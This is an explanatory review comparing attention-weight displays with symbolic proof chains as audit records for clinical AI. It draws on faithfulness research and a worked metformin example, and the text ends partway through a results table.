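# Attention weights and symbolic proof chains as records for auditing clinical AI

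## Two ways to account for a clinical AI decision

Clinical AI systems help with medical decisions, such as by flagging a dangerous prescription, looking for disease in a chest X-ray, or estimating how likely a hospital patient is to fall. Some apply rules that people wrote. Many newer ones are neural networks, which learn from examples how to turn an input into an output and store what they learned as a very large set of numbers. When a system goes wrong or a doctor doubts it, somebody has to audit it, which means using a stored record to check how it produced a particular output and whether it should have.

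How much an auditor can establish depends on the kind of record. Some systems offer an explanation that someone derives from the model afterwards, while others log the steps that led to the output.

### One patient, two records

Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes and poor kidney function takes metformin. The patient's latest estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, is 27. According to the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), patients should neither start nor continue metformin if their eGFR is below 30, because the drug can then raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a potentially deadly build-up of acid in the blood. A clinical AI system raises an alert to stop the metformin.

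Suppose a neural network raised the alert after processing the clinic note. Its record might be a copy of the note with "eGFR 27" and "metformin" shaded dark. The shading follows the attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position of the input counts in a weighted sum inside the network. If a rule engine raised the alert instead, its record is a proof chain, the sequence of facts and rule applications that leads to the conclusion: metformin is on the medication list, the laboratory reported an eGFR of 27, 27 is below 30, and the label's rule is to stop metformin when eGFR is below 30, so the patient should stop taking it.

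Both records point to the same number, 27. The shaded note doesn't include a limit, a comparison, or any sign of whether 27 is too low or too high, so the doctor fills these in from memory. The proof chain states each of them on its own line, which the doctor can dispute.

The shaded note is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that someone reads off or computes separately from the steps that decide it. The rule engine is traceable by construction, meaning its recorded steps are the ones that produced the output. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, makes much the same distinction and traces the by-construction approach back to expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s such as MYCIN, which could list the rules behind a diagnosis.

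Rules alone do not make a system traceable, though. In 79 of those 273 studies, researchers extracted rules from a neural network after training it. The resulting rule list may look just like a proof chain, but it is still post-hoc because the network made the decision.

Attention is harder to classify. The network computes its attention weights on the way to the output, so they are part of the calculation. But someone who sees a large weight on "eGFR 27" and concludes that the kidney value was the reason for the alert is making an inference afterwards. The weighted sum is one operation among many, and the display leaves out whatever the network did with the sum next. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, and they use attention as their example. Attention has done well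 in some tests. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, found that attention, properly used, was an efficient and faithful way to interpret predictions, while several rival methods were too unreliable to trust. A good test result makes the inference safer, but attention displays are still post-hoc explanations when people use them as reasons, because the reasons are inferred.

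### What an audit needs from a record

Someone auditing the metformin alert needs five things:

1. The record reflects what caused the output. If the network actually reacted to the name of the kidney clinic in the letterhead, a record that points to the eGFR sends the auditor the wrong way.
2. It omits nothing decisive. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call this completeness: enough detail about the variables and values to understand what the model is doing, which a vague ranking of importance doesn't give.
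3. Someone else can reproduce it. The same input and the same version of the system should give the same output and the same record.
4. A reviewer can name a wrong step. "That blood sample came from another patient" names one. "The shading looks odd" doesn't.
5. Somebody keeps it, along with the version of the system that was running. Stan and colleagues recommend logging rule paths, reports of violated constraints and links to versions. The versions matter more than one might think. Before the 2016 change, metformin labels used blood creatinine as the measure of kidney function and not eGFR, so an auditor looking at an old alert has to know which rule was in force that day.

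A record can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a hospital could store every attention map and reproduce each one exactly without knowing whether any of them reflects what caused the alert.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The research literature calls the first requirement faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what made the model give its output. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In a clinic, plausibility means how well the explanation agrees with what an expert would cite.

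A thought experiment in *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can look sensible to a radiologist without being faithful to the model. X-ray images often carry an L or R to mark the patient's left or right side. In the thought experiment, every image with a fracture has an R and every image without one has an L, so a network trained on them could score very well by using only the letter. Explanation method A highlights the letter, while method B highlights random patches of bone. A radiologist would find B more sensible, and B would also score higher on overlap with real fractures because it sometimes hits one by chance, but only A is faithful, because it shows what the network used. The paper cites earlier work in which a pneumonia network sometimes relied on such markers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, makes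 the same point about real heatmaps, which may overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing without reflecting the evidence that the model used.

The shaded eGFR in the metformin note is highly plausible because a doctor would cite the same value. But a doctor who compares the shading with medical knowledge is testing only plausibility, and would be just as satisfied if the letterhead had actually triggered the alert. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person who relies on it believes it. They would exclude human judgement from faithfulness tests, arguing that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation.

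That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task and model, so the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

One way to avoid the difficulty of checking explanations is to use models that don't need them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. For high-stakes decisions, she wants to replace black boxes with interpretable models, such as short rule lists and point scores, whose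 calculations a person can follow.

The core argument is that any explanation of a true black box "must be wrong" somewhere. A typical explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, people could just use the copy. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

A model built to imitate another may closely match its predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. In Rudin's example, the original model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. An imitation that uses race could match those predictions quite well and give race as the reason, though the original never used it. Heatmaps have a different defect, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin shows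 one image whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical.

The argument about imperfect copies does not apply to attention, because an attention display is not an imitation model. The objection that an explanation shows where a model attends but not how it uses the information applies directly. The shaded eGFR has the same defect in text, since the display shows neither a limit nor a comparison.

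Jacovi and Goldberg share Rudin's premise that an explanation loses information and so must deviate from the model somewhere. But they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that one could call a method faithful enough for a given task or even for a single input. An auditor reviewing one metformin alert would need the single-input version, which Jacovi and Goldberg pose as an open challenge to the field. Afroogh and colleagues would rather stop trying to explain opaque models to their users, and have experts verify predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. A hospital could learn from this how often its metformin alerts are right, but not why a particular alert fired.

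### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin's advice would be expensive if interpretable models made more mistakes. Rudin calls it a myth that they must, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or eGFR. One piece of evidence comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes in more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The algorithm that found them, CORELS, searches for the rule list that minimises

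(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models elsewhere. A finite dataset usually admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model too, but the argument doesn't guarantee one, and Rudin grants that finding it can be computationally very hard.

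Much of the later evidence concerns generalised additive models. These predict an outcome as a sum of separate curves,

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ),

so that eGFR, say, has one curve of its own that a doctor can look at. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, gathered 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, 430 datasets in all, and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to lead on larger datasets and on those with more variables, though that lead shrank over the years. The comparison was kind to the additive models in one respect: the median dataset had seven variables, and most of the networks whose depth the papers reported had a single hidden layer. A modern network fed a whole hospital record is a different opponent.

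In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with added terms for pairs of variables on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. To mimic unfamiliar cases, they then removed whole regions from the training data and tested on those regions. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a strong black-box method, on 18 of 22 datasets. That would matter to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data, but none of the 22 datasets is clinical, and two of them account for more than half of the average advantage.

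Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, compared an interpretable score with a black-box model using 54,209 admissions to three Johns Hopkins hospitals. To build the score, they kept the checklist that nurses already fill in, added some variables from the record, and let an algorithm reset the points. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a random high-risk patient above a random low-risk one (0.5 is guessing). The existing checklist scored 0.86, the new points 0.91, and the black-box method XGBoost 0.94. The interpretable score was therefore less accurate than XGBoost, but the size of the gap is uncertain because falls were rare and the researchers inferred risk mainly from how many preventive measures the staff had taken. Part of XGBoost's advantage may have come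 from better predicting what nurses do. The point score also held up better when the researchers changed the cutoff for high risk.

A weaker version of Rudin's claim holds for tabular data. Interpretable models often lose no accuracy and usually lose little, but the loss grows when the outcome depends on many variables acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of additive models. Auditors can easily inspect a curve that shows risk rising as eGFR falls, but the curve isn't a rule for stopping metformin at 30. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) points out that an interpretable model does not automatically provide decision logic that a hospital can execute and maintain.

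### Images and free text

The standard objection to Rudin is that much medical data doesn't come in tables. A single pixel means nothing, and a word in a clinic note means little without the words around it. Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, and proposes prototype networks. Such a network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities, so it can display the same comparisons it uses to compute its output. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the black-box models from which the early versions were derived.

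Results on chest X-rays are more mixed. Wienholt and colleagues trained two prototype networks with their default settings on a collection of 223,414 images. One stayed near chance, and the other gave meaningful predictions for only a few of the 14 labels. Their own design, MedicalPatchNet, did much better. It cuts the image into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so each square's contribution to the result is explicit. Its AUROC was only slightly lower than that of an ordinary network of the same type, at 0.907 against 0.908 on ten findings and 0.902 against 0.911 on all 14, with pneumonia the weak spot. But the design can't combine signs from distant parts of the chest, such as an enlarged heart together with fluid in both lungs. It also doesn't show how the network arrives at each square's score, so an auditor has to guess what the network found there.

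Few researchers have checked whether designs like these give faithful explanations. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined 101 core papers on prototype methods in medical imaging in *Deep Prototype Learning*. Only 26 offered explicit explanations by image part or by similar case, and four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

There is even less evidence for free text, since the large comparisons of additive models and black boxes cover only tables. The metformin patient's eGFR is in a laboratory field, so a rule can use it directly. But whether the patient still takes the drug may appear only in a sentence of the clinic note, such as "stopped metformin in March because of nausea", and a program has to turn that sentence into a fact before a rule can use it. Neural language models do this best. An interpretable model can then work from the extracted facts, but an auditor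 will also want to know how the network extracted them from the note.

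## How attention weights are computed and displayed

The shading on the metformin note comes from a calculation short enough to do by hand for three words. In the worked example below, the darkest word contributes least to the alert.

### From words to weights

A network that processes text first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then mixes information from the surrounding text into each list. The result is the token's hidden state. A clinic note can have hundreds of hidden states, and the network has to reduce them to one list before it can output a single probability. Attention does this in four steps:

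1. A scoring function gives each hidden state a score, which can be any number.
2. A function named softmax turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1.
3. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The output layer turns that sum into a prediction.

Designs differ mainly in how they compute the scores. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention for translating English into French. Each time their network is about to produce a French word, it compares its own current state s with the hidden state hⱼ of every English word:

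eⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W s + U hⱼ)

Training sets the numbers in W, U and v, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The usual name is additive attention, because the formula adds the two states together before scoring them. Softmax and the weighted sum follow:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / [exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)]

c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, around a cheaper score. Learned matrices turn each hidden state into three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To score position j on behalf of position i, the network multiplies the query of i by the key of j, number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the lists' length d:

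eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices, this becomes scaled dot-product attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps softmax from giving nearly all the weight to one token. Longer query and key vectors tend to have larger dot products. With d = 64, three tokens might have dot products of 16, 8 and 0, and softmax would give the first token more than 0.999 of the weight, leaving very little signal for training. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into more even weights.

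Bahdanau and colleagues displayed their weights as a greyscale grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and lighter squares for larger weights. The grid for "European Economic Area" shows that the network correctly matched the words to "zone économique européenne" in reverse order. A clinic note shaded by attention weight shows one row of such a grid. Anyone who knows both languages can check which French word belongs to which English one, but there is no comparable set of correct matches for checking the weights behind a metformin alert.

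### Three tokens by hand

Suppose "metformin", "eGFR" and "27" score 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the output layer reduces each hidden state to one number, its output value, and that positive values make the alert more likely. The output values, in the same order, are 0.2, 1 and 9.

| Token | Score | Weight | Output value | Weight × value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | 2 | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 11% |
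| eGFR | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 | 21% |
| 27 | 0 | 0.090 | 9 | 0.810 | 68% |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts the total of 1.188 to a probability of 0.77. On the shaded note, "metformin" would be by far the darkest word. "27" would be the palest because it has only 9% of the attention weight, even though it contributes 68% of the total.

Deleting words gives more reason to doubt the display. If we delete "27" and keep the other two hidden states the same, softmax redistributes its weight and the probability drops to 0.60. If we instead delete "metformin", the most heavily weighted word, most of its weight goes to "eGFR" and some to "27", and the probability rises to 0.96, making the alert stronger.

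The output doesn't determine the weights either. Weights of 0, 0.9765 and 0.0235 give the same total as before, 0 + 0.9765 + 0.2115 = 1.188, so the alert is unchanged, but the display now shades "eGFR" almost black and leaves "metformin" white. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but it can come arbitrarily close. The three weights have to satisfy only two conditions, that they sum to 1 and that they produce a total of 1.188, so "metformin" could have any weight from 0 to about 0.89, with the other two adjusted to match.

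Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. A real attention head outputs a list of numbers rather than one, so the weights must satisfy more conditions, but a long text has more weights to adjust. In BERT, a widely studied transformer from Google, each head's list has 64 numbers. A text of 512 tokens therefore leaves at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions in which the weights could change without affecting the head's output. Most clinic notes are long enough for this to apply.

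The proof concerns which weights could have produced the output. It does not imply that the network, which computed one particular set, would ever compute another from the same note. Whether trained networks can work with quite different weights has to be tested experimentally. Brunner and colleagues also suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, as a partial remedy. This changes nothing for short texts, but the corrected weights resemble the raw ones less as texts get longer.

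### Hidden states are already mixtures

The number 27 could be an age or a bed number, so it isn't alarming by itself. If the hidden state at "27" has an output value of 9, the network has presumably already mixed "eGFR" into it. So part of the shading on "27" is due to "eGFR", and some might be due to the name of the kidney clinic in the letterhead.

These models deliberately mix information from other words into each word's state. Bahdanau and colleagues run one network forwards through the sentence and another backwards, so that each word's state summarises what comes before and after it. In a transformer, every layer mixes the states again. Brunner and colleagues found that a token's contribution to its own state in BERT shrinks with each layer, though it usually remains the largest single contribution, and that most of the rest comes from nearby words. Shading the word at a given position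 to show its attention weight is therefore a reasonable approximation in the early layers but a poorer one in later layers.

### A weight is half of a contribution

Each position contributes its transformed hidden state, multiplied by its weight, to the weighted sum. If the state is tiny, even a large weight adds little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both factors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Full stops, commas and the marker BERT inserts to separate passages had very large weights but contributed little because their transformed states were so small.

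This is probably because the weights have to sum to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to collect, so the network puts the spare weight somewhere harmless. Common words also had small states. Rarer words tended to have larger states (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to the weight (0.06).

The three-token example exaggerates the problem because its output values differ by a factor of 45, whereas the size of the states in BERT typically varied by about 22% around the average. The attention weight is therefore a better guide to how much a token contributes to a head's output for ordinary words than for punctuation.

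The sign of a state's output value matters as well as its size, because a negative value pushes the output down. Suppose the output value of "27" were −9 instead of 9. The total would fall to −0.43 and the probability to 0.39, but all three weights, and so the shading, would stay the same. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, note that heatmaps of feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input influenced the output, usually have one colour for features that support the output and another for features that suppress it. An attention weight alone can't show this distinction because it is always between 0 and 1.

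### Combining heads and layers

A transformer computes attention weights separately in each head of each layer. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one note produces 144 grids of weights. The display's designer has to choose how to reduce these grids to a single row of shading, and developers who use attention to cite the source of a generated sentence face the same choice.

The simplest answer is to average over the heads and show the last layer. But averaging blends heads that do different jobs, and the last layer's weights apply to states that have been through all the earlier mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens. Their method allows for the residual connections in a transformer, which add each layer's input to its output so that a position keeps much of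 what it had. For each layer, rollout averages the heads into one matrix A and mixes in the identity matrix I, which stands for every position passing its content to itself:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers together:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The multiplication sums the contributions of every path from an input token to the final position. If the final position gives "27" a corrected weight of 0.3, and "27" gives "eGFR" a corrected weight of 0.4 one layer below, that path adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the total for "eGFR".

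Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout, which is a big improvement, but on a task where one or two words determine the answer. On a model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence, they compared attention with a different measure of importance, based on how sensitive the output is to each word. There the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights.

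Rollout also has most of the problems above. It uses only the weights, so it ignores the size of the states and everything the network does between attention steps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it is also not specific to the predicted class. For the same input, the rollout map for "stop metformin" would be identical to the map for "continue metformin". *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity, when combining heads.

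In models that generate text, each position can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that, without a correction, this biases rollout towards the start of the text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that also takes images, and large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method.

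In the test closest to medicine, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*) trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 blood and metabolic measurements. They compared the rollout ranking of the measurements with a gradient-based attribution. The two methods shared between half and three-quarters of their top six measurements on average, but the correlation across all 72 was close to zero.

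Depth also made the rows of the rollout matrix more alike. With 11 layers they were almost identical, so rollout gave nearly the same result for every position. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads information through a network, but say it should not be treated as a faithful attribution.

### RETAIN

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a network for patient records that avoids several of these problems. Its input is a series of visits, each with a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The network learns a list of numbers uₖ for each code k and represents visit j by vⱼ, the sum of the lists for that visit's codes, so vⱼ contains no information from other visits.

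Two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, then work through the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces a visit-level weight αⱼ, using softmax. The other produces what Choi and colleagues call variable-level weights, a list βⱼ of numbers between −1 and 1, with one for each number in vⱼ. The summary of the patient is

c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ),

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Since βⱼ applies to the numbers inside vⱼ and not to the codes themselves, neither kind of weight shows how much a given diagnosis mattered. For that Choi and colleagues provide a separate formula. The contribution of code k in visit j is

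ω = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ uₖ) xⱼₖ,

where W is the output layer and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code is present and 0 if not. The formula includes the size of the state as well as its weight, and it can be negative. Apart from a constant, the contributions of all the codes add up exactly to the score that the network turns into a probability.

RETAIN predicted heart failure almost as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network. Choi and colleagues used data from 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who didn't. RETAIN's AUROC was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for the recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression on counts of the codes.

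Choi and colleagues describe an example patient who had skin problems for some time before showing signs of heart-rhythm, valve and artery disease. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. When they added two drugs for the rhythm disorder to the record, the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, as one would hope, but the contributions of the valve disease and the rhythm disorder in the last visit also shrank, though nobody had edited those codes.

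That happened because α and β depend on the whole record, while the contribution formula treats them as fixed. The formula breaks down one calculation exactly, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if a code were missing, just as the 11% share of "metformin" couldn't be used to predict that deleting the word would strengthen the alert. The formula also doesn't explain how the two recurrent networks arrived at α and β.

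A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that multiplying α and dividing β by the same number leaves the result unchanged. The α weights must sum to 1, but they can still shift between visits if the β values change to compensate. Two visits with α of 0.5 each and β of 0.2 each have the same effect as visits with α of 0.8 and 0.2 and β of 0.125 and 0.5. A display of α alone would show two equal visits in the first case and one dominant visit in the second. The contribution formula avoids this problem because it uses the product of α and β.

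The same reviewer objected that the case for interpretability rested on a single patient. Another asked whether Choi and colleagues had tested whether people found the predictions easier to interpret.

*TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024) applies RETAIN's two-level design, with some changes, to predicting Alzheimer's disease and deaths in intensive care. Its β weights also go through softmax, so they can't be negative. A further multi-layer network turns the weighted sum into the prediction, so RETAIN's exact breakdown by code no longer holds.

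### A sepsis model that displays time and measurements

Rosnati and Fortuin (2021), in *MGP-AttTCN*, adapted the idea to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They object to attention over recurrent states because the state at any hour also contains information from earlier hours, which makes a weight on that hour hard to interpret. Their model applies its weights directly to the patient's values.

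Nurses and laboratories take those values at irregular times, so a statistical model, a Gaussian process, first estimates all 24 vital signs and laboratory results for every hour. Two convolutional networks then compute a weight α for each hour and a weight β for each measurement at each hour. A measurement's contribution to the score is

α × β × estimated value.

The display is a grid with measurements along one side and hours along the other. Yellow squares mark values that raise the predicted probability of sepsis, and blue squares mark values that lower it. For the example patient, a fast heart rate shortly before the prediction is yellow, and a low prothrombin time (the time blood takes to clot) is blue. A clinician found the figure plausible, since sepsis tends to raise both heart rate and prothrombin time.

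However, the Gaussian process had inferred those low prothrombin values from the patient's other measurements, and nobody had measured them directly. Rosnati and Fortuin stopped the attention step from mixing hours, but the Gaussian process had already mixed measurements before that step. An auditor who looked up the blue squares in the laboratory record would find no result to check them against.

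Rosnati and Fortuin also trained a version of the model without α, the weights over time. On their own definition of sepsis, it predicted about as well as the full model. Since the model can reach similar accuracy without singling out particular hours, the full model's accuracy is no evidence that the highlighted hours are the ones that matter. The weights still affect the full model's output, because they multiply every value. Rosnati and Fortuin keep them for interpretability.

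The clinician's approval is evidence of plausibility, as is much of the support for attention in other specialties. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, describe a network that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves. It gives more weight to slow waves when the patient is more deeply unconscious, as neurophysiology would suggest. They consider this genuine insight into the model, but warn anaesthetists not to treat a large weight on one moment of the recording as proof that the moment caused the estimate.

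## Tests of whether attention weights explain a prediction

To test whether attention weights are faithful, researchers compare them with other measures of each word's influence, or change the weights and see whether the prediction changes. Many of these experiments grew out of a dispute that began in 2019, and several used hospital records. Most of the networks in that dispute were recurrent, so the results below are partly of historical interest. Newer tests on transformers follow them.

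### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with attention on a range of texts, including discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. One network predicted whether a summary was labelled with the code for diabetes, and another classified anaemia as chronic or acute. They then scored the importance of every word in two ways. The gradient score measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted.

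To compare these scores with the attention weights, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. When τ is 0.4, the rankings agree on the order of 70% of the pairs, and when it is 0.8, they agree on 90%.

| Discharge summaries | Gradient, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, simple encoder |
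|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The last column comes from a simpler network, which computes each word's hidden state from that word alone and then takes the attention-weighted average. Its attention weights match the gradients far more closely. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference comes from the recurrent network's hidden states, which mix in information from other words. The gap was even larger on a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts, where τ was 0.17 for the recurrent network and 0.84 for the simple one.

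This test has a weakness: τ counts all pairs of words equally, including pairs of words that don't matter. The diabetes summaries average 1,858 words. If five of those words determine the prediction, they appear in only about half a percent of the pairs, so attention could rank all five correctly and still get a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains their results. Irrelevant words should also have lowered the τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but on average it was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between either measure and attention.

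*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the comparison on outcomes that hospitals might want to predict. It used MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and 25 acute-care conditions. It also used Massachusetts General Hospital's records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery to predict readmission because of complications. The correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the recurrent network and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the simple one. The weak agreement therefore extended beyond one hospital's discharge summaries.

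### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested their second expectation by changing the attention weights in trained networks. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The output often barely changed, even for texts in which a single word had received much of the attention.

They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. For classification tasks, the output could change by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the network had put the most weight on "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, which means strongly negative. A reader would therefore attribute the same prediction to different words depending on which weights they saw. For many texts, the search found weights almost as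 different from the originals as the measure of difference allows.

Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace think that a few words indicate diabetes so reliably that the network has to attend to them. Summaries of patients without diabetes contain no such words, and their weights could easily be changed without changing the prediction. The metformin alert is also a positive detection based on a few telling words, so attention might explain it better than the averages suggest. However, τ was lower for patients with diabetes than for those without, so the correlation test did not show this exception.

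In the follow-up on clinical notes, changing the attention weights also left most predictions unchanged. This was true even for the simple network, whose attention agreed well with the gradients. Attention weights can therefore agree well with another measure even when different weights could have produced the same output.

Jain and colleagues also replaced the attention weights with weights from a logistic regression they trained on word counts. This model gives every word one fixed coefficient, and they converted the sizes of the coefficients into weights. The substitute weights often differed considerably from the learned ones. When they put the substitutes into the trained recurrent network, its AUROC for death within a year fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. For complications of knee surgery, it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The largest loss was on the 25 conditions, from 0.86 to 0.81.

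The network needed some form of attention, since its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.13 lower across the five tasks without an attention layer. But the logistic regression's AUROC was within 0.01 of the network with attention on every task, and its predictions are sums of word coefficients that an auditor can list. This supports Rudin's case for interpretable models on free text, at least compared with the networks of 2019. However, the regression uses word counts, which ignore word order, so it can't tell which of two drugs a note says the patient stopped.

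### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so no trained network had produced the altered weights. Finding weights that yield a similar prediction is easy when a review has 179 words and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

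They proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent network. They measured accuracy by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

The simplest test gives every word an equal weight. If the network performs just as well, attention was unnecessary and its weights can't explain much. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. On two sets of news texts, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those sets as unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions.

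Another test measures how much the weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the network from eight different random starting points. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between runs, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are less surprising.

To find out whether a real network could produce such weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete network that has to copy the original's outputs while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

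(difference in output) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

so a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. The adversaries succeeded to a considerable extent. On a scale where 0 means identical weights and 0.69 is the maximum difference, one diabetes adversary averaged 0.41 and still had an F1 of 0.775, the same as the original. An anaemia adversary averaged 0.48 with an F1 of 0.942. Their outputs differed from the originals' by less than 0.02 on average. But the weights were less extreme than those from the search on single texts, and for patients with diabetes they were again hard to change.

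The last test asks whether the learned weights are useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a simple network that processes each word on its own, supplied it with fixed weights from various sources, and trained it on the same task. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
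| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

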